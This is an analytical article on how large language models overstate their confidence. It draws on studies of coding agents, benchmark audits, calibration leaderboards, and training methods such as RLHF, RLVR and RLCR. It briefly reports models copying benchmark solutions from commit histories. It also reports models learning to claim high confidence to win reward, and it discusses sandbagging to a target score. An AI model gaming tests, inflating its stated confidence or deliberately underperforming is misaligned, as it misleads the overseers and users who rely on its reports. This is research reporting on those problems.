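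That number is less impressive than it looks. As long as a is positive, the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the original estimates barely distinguish patches that work from those that don't, the fitted curve will put nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 35%. The adjusted estimates are useful for planning but not for choosing which patches to check.

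The correction also depends on conditions staying the same. If the team moves to harder tasks or a better model, the old curve will pull estimates towards a success rate that no longer applies, and the team will have to collect new outcomes and refit the curve.

### What broken benchmark tasks change

All of these results depend on the benchmark's tests to tell a working patch from a failed one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) casts doubt on those tests, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In a closer review, investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher, because the closer review covered only the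 flagged tasks.

Most of the faults cause good patches to fail. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions leave out requirements or suggest the wrong behaviour. If an agent predicted success on such a task and wrote a sound patch, the benchmark would record a failure, and the prediction would count as overconfident.

The audit doesn't show which of the 100 sampled tasks were broken, but it allows a worst-case calculation. If 30 were broken, and the benchmark marked a correct patch as a failure on every one, the actual success rates would be 30 percentage points higher.

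| Model | Predicted after the work | Recorded success | Highest possible, 30% broken | Highest possible, 34.1% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 61% |

If 30% of the tasks were broken, all three models are still overconfident, though Claude's gap shrinks from 34 points to 4. At the engineers' higher figure, Claude's gap disappears. A random sample of 100 tasks could easily have a slightly higher or lower share of broken tasks than the full set. Gemini is overconfident under any reasonable assumption, and GPT probably is, but whether Claude is depends on how many tasks were broken.

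The worst case is very unlikely, however, because models that solved between 22% and 35% of the whole sample would have had to write a correct patch for every broken task. Some faults also raise the recorded success rates. Tests that check too little let incomplete patches pass, and this was the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If that happened in these runs, it raised the recorded success rates too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

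Scale Labs, which maintains the benchmark, has also tested these models. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the success rates are 41% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 43% for Gemini 3 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.5. These runs used the full public set of tasks and different software around the models, so the rates can't directly replace those in the study, but they suggest that Gemini's 22% was partly due to the setup. If the models had made the same predictions about patches that succeeded at Scale Labs' rates, Gemini's gap between predicted and actual success would be 34 points instead of 55, and Claude's would be 15.

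Mislabeled outcomes in the benchmark also make the estimates look worse at separating successes from failures than they are, because some patches recorded as failures were correct and deserved their high estimates. In the same worst case, if those correct patches got estimates like those of the recorded successes, the AUROC of estimates made after the work would rise from 0.58 to about 0.65 for GPT and from 0.55 to about 0.58 for Claude, which would still be poor.

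OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. Scale Labs now runs a second version and lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on it. A model that succeeds on 99% of its tasks can overestimate its average success by at most one percentage point, so the gaps measured on models from 2025 don't show how newer models would do on the same kind of work. Testing whether newer models are overconfident requires tasks that they often fail.

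### Forecasts and experience of failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested more models, on benchmarks other than SWE-bench Pro. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

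Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and their AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore don't cover reasoning models as people normally use them.

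In the next experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, so accepting was worthwhile only when the chance of success was above 50%. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept half the offers and earn an average of $0.50 per offer, while one that accepted everything would break even. The model could see earlier offers and their outcomes, so it could learn from its losses.

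GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, kept accepting offers, and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It had become more careful overall, refusing offers that looked mildly favourable by its own estimates. Those estimates fell only a little and remained too high, and its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at picking the right tasks. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model lowered its average estimate to 50%, even after failing about half the tasks it had tried.

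The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. This supports using stated percentages to measure confidence, because those percentages predicted what the models did. It also means that the losses came mainly from bad estimates, and that better reasoning about risk would not have fixed them.

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended below where it had started. Several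 recovered part of the loss when asked to reflect on their submitted answer. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence during its runs in Kaddour and colleagues' study, while these Sonnet models gained it. The studies used different models, tasks and methods. Here the working agent rated itself after each step, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent inspect the record at three points. Whether confidence rises or falls probably depends a good deal on which agent is asked and how. Confidence did not reliably become more informative in either study as the work progressed. OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tasks and models' prior exposure to them, so the exact gaps deserve caution here too.

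Barkan and colleagues also point out that poor self-knowledge limits some kinds of misuse. To hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low score, a model would have to predict which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would fail some questions it had predicted it would get right and score below its target, which testers might notice.

### A comparison with people

Over two years, Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do on tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn sketches, and then to estimate how many answers they had got right. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's 2025 account of the study, people lowered their estimates after the task. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18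 right answers, get 15, and then guess that they got about 16. The chatbots did not lower theirs, and if anything became more overconfident.

Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, but it identified fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 identified an average of 12.5, about as many as the human participants, so Gemini's poor score did not reflect a general limit of chatbots at the time.

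However, Barkan and colleagues, summarising the same study, note that the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. The study also covered only short questions and chatbots from 2025 and earlier. Barkan and colleagues considered it far too expensive to collect human estimates for the long coding tasks described above, and nobody else seems to have done so. It therefore isn't known whether a programmer reviewing a colleague's patch would do better than 0.58.

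### Are stronger models better calibrated?

The longest public record of how well models judge their own answers comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions by subject experts. Each model gives an answer and a percentage for its confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration among the leading models of the time. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard publishes each model's accuracy next to its calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root of the result, so large gaps count for more.

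When the benchmark launched, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. In late November 2026, the 22 models on the leaderboard with accuracy below 10% still had an average error of 80, while the six with accuracy above 40% and a published error averaged 42. Stronger models have lower errors, but this error, like ECE, can fall simply because accuracy has risen. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer will have an error of about 85 if it gets 5% right and 45 if it gets 45% right.

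The published figures allow a rough test of whether stated confidence has also changed. A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every group.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 89% |
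| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |

Accuracy rises about tenfold from the top to the bottom of the table, while the last column stays between 80% and 97% with no clear trend. The models' confidence was always high, so most of the improvement in their calibration seems to have come from answering more questions correctly.

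Some exceptions show that calibration can improve separately from accuracy. Another model on the leaderboard has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence can't have been above 67%. A much weaker model, with 20% accuracy, has an error of 34, which is lower than GPT-5.4 Pro's. A model's capability is therefore a fairly poor guide to how far users can trust its percentages. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly reports that GPT-5.5 led an index of ten capability tests but was also more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

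The exam exaggerates overconfidence in two ways. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance). This selects for questions that look easier to a model than they are, at least for the models that did the filtering. The official answers also contain mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

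Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between a model's confidence and the presence of such an error. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from the exam marking confident, correct answers as wrong. The correction may slightly inflate the models' scores, because the experts who repaired the questions had models' answers as supporting evidence. Even if the whole gain is real, ten points would close at most a quarter of a gap of 40 or 50.

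The newest models often have no calibration figures to compare. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no figure for its calibration error.

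## How training for correct answers raises confidence

Every model in those comparisons had finished its training. After pretraining alone, a model's token probabilities are often well calibrated, so much of the excess confidence seems to come from later stages of training.

### Calibration after pretraining

Pretraining penalises overconfidence directly. At each token of the training text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token. Suppose a certain word follows a certain kind of passage 60% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.98 when q is 90% and reaches its minimum, 0.67, when q is 60%. The logarithmic loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

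Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to whole texts. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, the model can still easily be improved by training. Once no such improvement is left, texts above the threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of the training data. They compare this to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. This condition is weaker than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold.

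The best-known early evidence for this account is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that models carry usable signals about whether their answers are right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. However, multiple-choice questions are a favourable case for calibration, because each possible answer has only one wording.

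A pretrained model is also calibrated to its training text, which can differ from the truth. *Innovation* (2026) points this out about an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which counts any statement that the source of the training documents can produce as a fact. If 70% of the relevant pages repeat a myth, a well-calibrated text predictor will give the myth a probability of about 70%. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming error-free training text, and note that real text should lead to even more errors.

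### Why calibrated models still make things up

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model would do roughly this if it spread its probability over many dates and then had to write one of them. Each date's probability may be appropriately low, but a user who asks once sees only a single definite date.

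Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from good calibration when the training text doesn't settle a fact. They use the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. They then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements and δ as the mismatch at the threshold, the result is:

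error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. This is wrong for all the valid statements, which make up half of its test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, at least. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

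For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how often the model will get such facts wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation would be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction of about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion, so the simple rule needs a very large data set.

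Hallucination is avoidable despite these results. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Its stated confidence in its answers could still be perfectly accurate.

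### Scoring that rewards guessing

The later stages of training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold that the test-maker chooses. The expected score for answering is then

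p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than declining, which scores zero, only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

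The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one declines to answer, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give a little. The nine include Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. On SWE-bench, an agent that says it couldn't fix a bug scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken patch and says the bug is fixed.

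In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with safeguard |
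|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would therefore reject it.

The table also shows how often each model declined to answer without the safeguard. The score at penalty 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on about 30% of the questions and declined about 33%. GPT-5 was wrong on 44% and declined only 7%. Caution lowered Claude's accuracy on a test where it already ranked last. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt said that declining would earn nothing.

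In another part of the experiment, the prompt stated the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage.

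The experiment shows which behaviour the scoring rules favour in finished models, but not whether scoring by accuracy made these models overconfident. Training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing them would test this directly.

### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer, such as a person's birthday when nobody has published it. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

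Kate Soule, who manages technical products for IBM's Granite models, says in the company's online publication, IBM Think, that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. The proposed scoring accounts for this, because such a model scores zero while one that answers what it knows scores above zero. Soule also expects some hallucinations to remain whatever the benchmarks reward, and wants separate tools to check whether evidence supports a model's statements.

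A more serious difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely say how bad a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing in nearly all ordinary use, where prompts don't mention them. The paper's three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave out useful answers such as "probably in autumn, but I'm not sure".

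Developers could instead change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Vempala told IBM Think that this might have side effects, because nobody fully understands why ordinary next-token prediction works as well as it does.

The argument also explains only part of the overconfidence documented so far. It explains why a model would answer when it is unsure, but not why it would add that it is 95% certain, because a test that checks only the answer gives the same score to "Paris", "Paris, I think" and "definitely Paris".

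### The preference for assured answers

RLHF can reward confident wording itself. Developers typically train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, so that it predicts which ones people will prefer. They then use it to score the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A rater who can't verify an answer has to judge it by how it reads, and a confident answer probably looks more competent than a hesitant one.

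Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is marked as better. They gave each response a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and added an instruction explaining the scale. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

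The reward models chose the worse response much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better response had a low one than when neither response had a score. A language model trained against such a reward model can therefore raise its reward by claiming more confidence, without improving its answers.

Leng and colleagues compared two openly available language models with their versions from before RLHF, using multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Before RLHF, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores. Afterwards, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. One model's preference training used a separate reward model, while the other's used DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference comparisons.

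When researchers trained models on six sets of questions, ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy but worsened both expected calibration error (ECE) and the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. To check whether the reward model was responsible, the researchers corrected its preference for high scores and repeated the training with the same prompts. Calibration was better than with the uncorrected version. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison because the main difference between the runs was the reward model.

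It is less clear why the reward models prefer high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues tested the reward models, not the people whose choices trained them, and note that the training comparisons rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models may have learned that people like assured wording and extended this to numbers, and may also have learned a more general association between high scores and good work. The language models in the study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

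### Confidence under RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the human rater, and its reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in RLVR lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematical problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. During training, the model's mean token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

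The paper also reports that positive calibration error, which counts only the groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Its text gives these figures as results on the AIME problems, but they match the averages over all five test sets in the full results, where the rise for AIME alone is from 0.431 to 0.505.

| Average over five sets of mathematical problems | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
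|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token confidence: ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token confidence: positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Token confidence: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence: ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence: positive calibration error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

In the table, the only calibration error that rose was positive calibration error for token confidence, from 0.312 to 0.362. ECE fell for both token and stated confidence, and positive calibration error fell for stated confidence. The figure that rose is also the least reliable. By Ma and colleagues' definition, positive calibration error adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. But after training it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248, so the two figures must have been calculated in different ways.

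The headline confidence figures are inconsistent with the table too. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the AIME problems, so an average confidence of 0.98 would mean an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.37. The confidence curve probably comes from different data than the table, or from a different way of combining token probabilities. The curve is still good evidence that confidence rose during training, but it can't be combined with the accuracy figures to calculate how overconfident the model was.

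The decline in discrimination is easier to trust. After training, the model solved more problems, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. AUROC for stated confidence fell on all five sets of problems, to an average of 0.532, which is barely better than chance. AUROC for token confidence fell on four of the five.

RLVR is only one reason that stated confidence carries so little information. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model's stated confidence was already clustered around a few values before reinforcement learning, and GRPO did not spread it out. The model often gave right and wrong answers exactly the same confidence.

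### Does the reward require certainty?

Ma and colleagues argue that rising confidence is a structural consequence of RLVR. In Proposition 4.1, they claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution unless training explicitly encourages variety, but the proposition is false as stated.

The objective is the total probability the model gives to correct solutions. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and a wrong one, C.

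| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |

The first three models are all optimal, but only one of them always writes the same solution. The proof relies on a theorem about linear optimisation, by which at least one optimum lies at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where a model always writes the same solution. But the theorem doesn't imply that every optimum lies at a corner. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct solutions achieves the same reward, but then consider only the corners.

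The reward therefore permits a collapse onto one solution without requiring it, but the way training works can still push a model in that direction. Suppose a model writes correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time and a wrong solution otherwise. In the simplest mathematical version, where each solution has its own adjustable score, A's score rises twice as fast as B's because the model produces A twice as often. A's lead grows until the wrong solution has disappeared, and then the scores stop changing. Ma and colleagues also trained without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective counteracted this tendency.

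A model can collapse completely onto one response without becoming overconfident. If A and B are two wordings of the same correct proof, settling on one of them raises the model's token confidence but not its confidence that the result is correct.

Overconfidence appears when the model is just as sure of its answers to new problems that it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen because a model's probabilities change smoothly from one problem to the next, while correctness can change abruptly. Changing one number in a problem may make the model's preferred method wrong while barely changing its preference for that method. The argument is plausible but doesn't establish how often this happens, so the case that RLVR causes overconfidence depends on the measurements.

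### Why calibration sometimes improves

Ma and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, and tested both on the same five sets of problems. ECE fell in nine of the ten cases, which means calibration improved.

Higher accuracy probably explains most of this, since it can lower ECE by itself. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 11 points, while its ECE for stated confidence fell by only 6. Since the calibration error was positive, the model's average stated confidence probably rose from about 88% to about 93%. Training can therefore make a model both more confident and better calibrated, as long as accuracy rises faster than confidence.

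That explanation is harder to apply to the results for code. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three test sets, from 0.659 to 0.788 in the best case. AUROC doesn't improve just because a model is right more often, so the model's confidence seems to have become a better guide to which programs worked. Ma and colleagues don't explain why RLVR had this effect on code and the opposite effect on mathematics.

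The amount of guessing also varies among models trained to reason. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini had slightly lower accuracy but made far fewer errors, because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, though this is the company's own account. Rewarding correct answers leaves a model's stated confidence largely unconstrained, so that confidence depends on what else the developer rewards. Some recent methods also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

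## Training models to state accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added stated confidence to the reward used in RLVR. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

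where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer.

### How the reward works

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being correct (q = p), as with any proper scoring rule.

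If the calibration term were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an accurate 60% would bring an average penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, may encourage this, particularly in larger models. Adding a point for correctness removes the incentive. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance and zero for one that is certainly wrong, so the model earns the most by giving the most probable answer.

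Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Under the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, an answer given with an accurate 60% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.67. With one point for a right answer, its average score is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0. A larger reward for right answers would fix this example but not every case, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so one point for a right answer is enough.

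These results describe the behaviour that would earn the most reward. They don't guarantee that training will reach it.

### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA data set. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs in a third of the examples and both in another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

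RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR, and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Part of the ECE difference comes from a weak baseline. The researchers asked the ordinary model for its confidence only after training. Its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer.

A second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right is a stronger baseline. On HotpotQA it had an ECE of 0.07. On mathematical problems it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's main advantages are that it needs only one model and that it did better on unfamiliar questions.

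The written analysis of possible errors improved calibration less than the reward did. Without the analysis, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### The cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that training for calibration in this way makes models less accurate. Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME when they trained it with RLCR, compared with 40.0% after ordinary RLVR. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Fan and colleagues made the same comparison on wider sets of problems, as did Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*.

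| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
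| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

In all eight comparisons, RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy, usually by less than three percentage points. Ma and colleagues' ordinary model scored 60.4% without a request for confidence in the prompt. Measured against that score, the loss in their row would be about four points.

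Ma and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem about gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model. They define the model's confidence on a question as its average confidence across all the responses it might give. They assume that this average is too high and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. To raise accuracy, training shifts probability towards right responses, which also raises average confidence. To correct the overconfidence, training shifts probability towards less confident responses, which are more often wrong, so the two adjustments work against each other.

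The proof has a gap because it treats the success rate as fixed in calculating how to improve calibration. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and the model states 95% confidence in the right ones and 85% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, 40 points too high. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 91%, but the overconfidence shrinks to 31 points. Better accuracy improves calibration in this example, even though both of the theorem's assumptions hold.

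Another possible reason for the loss is RLCR's reward formula. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, a difference of 1.8. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01, a difference of 0.2. Under ordinary RLVR, the difference is always 1. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, a rare success on one of them has less influence on training. This would fit the large drop on the AIME. But this explanation is based on the reward formula alone, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can cancel part of the effect.

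### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), could work even if their explanation is wrong. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on correctness. The confidence tokens get a separate reward, which increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target. DCPO separates only the rewards, since both kinds of token still depend on the same weights.

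The target confidence for a response is the average of its outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the success rate of its group of attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the success rate is 25%, so the target is 62.5% for the right responses and 12.5% for the wrong ones. The group's success rate varies less by chance than a single outcome, which makes training steadier, and including the outcome trains the model to tell its right responses from its wrong ones.

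| Qwen3-8B, average over five sets of mathematical problems | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
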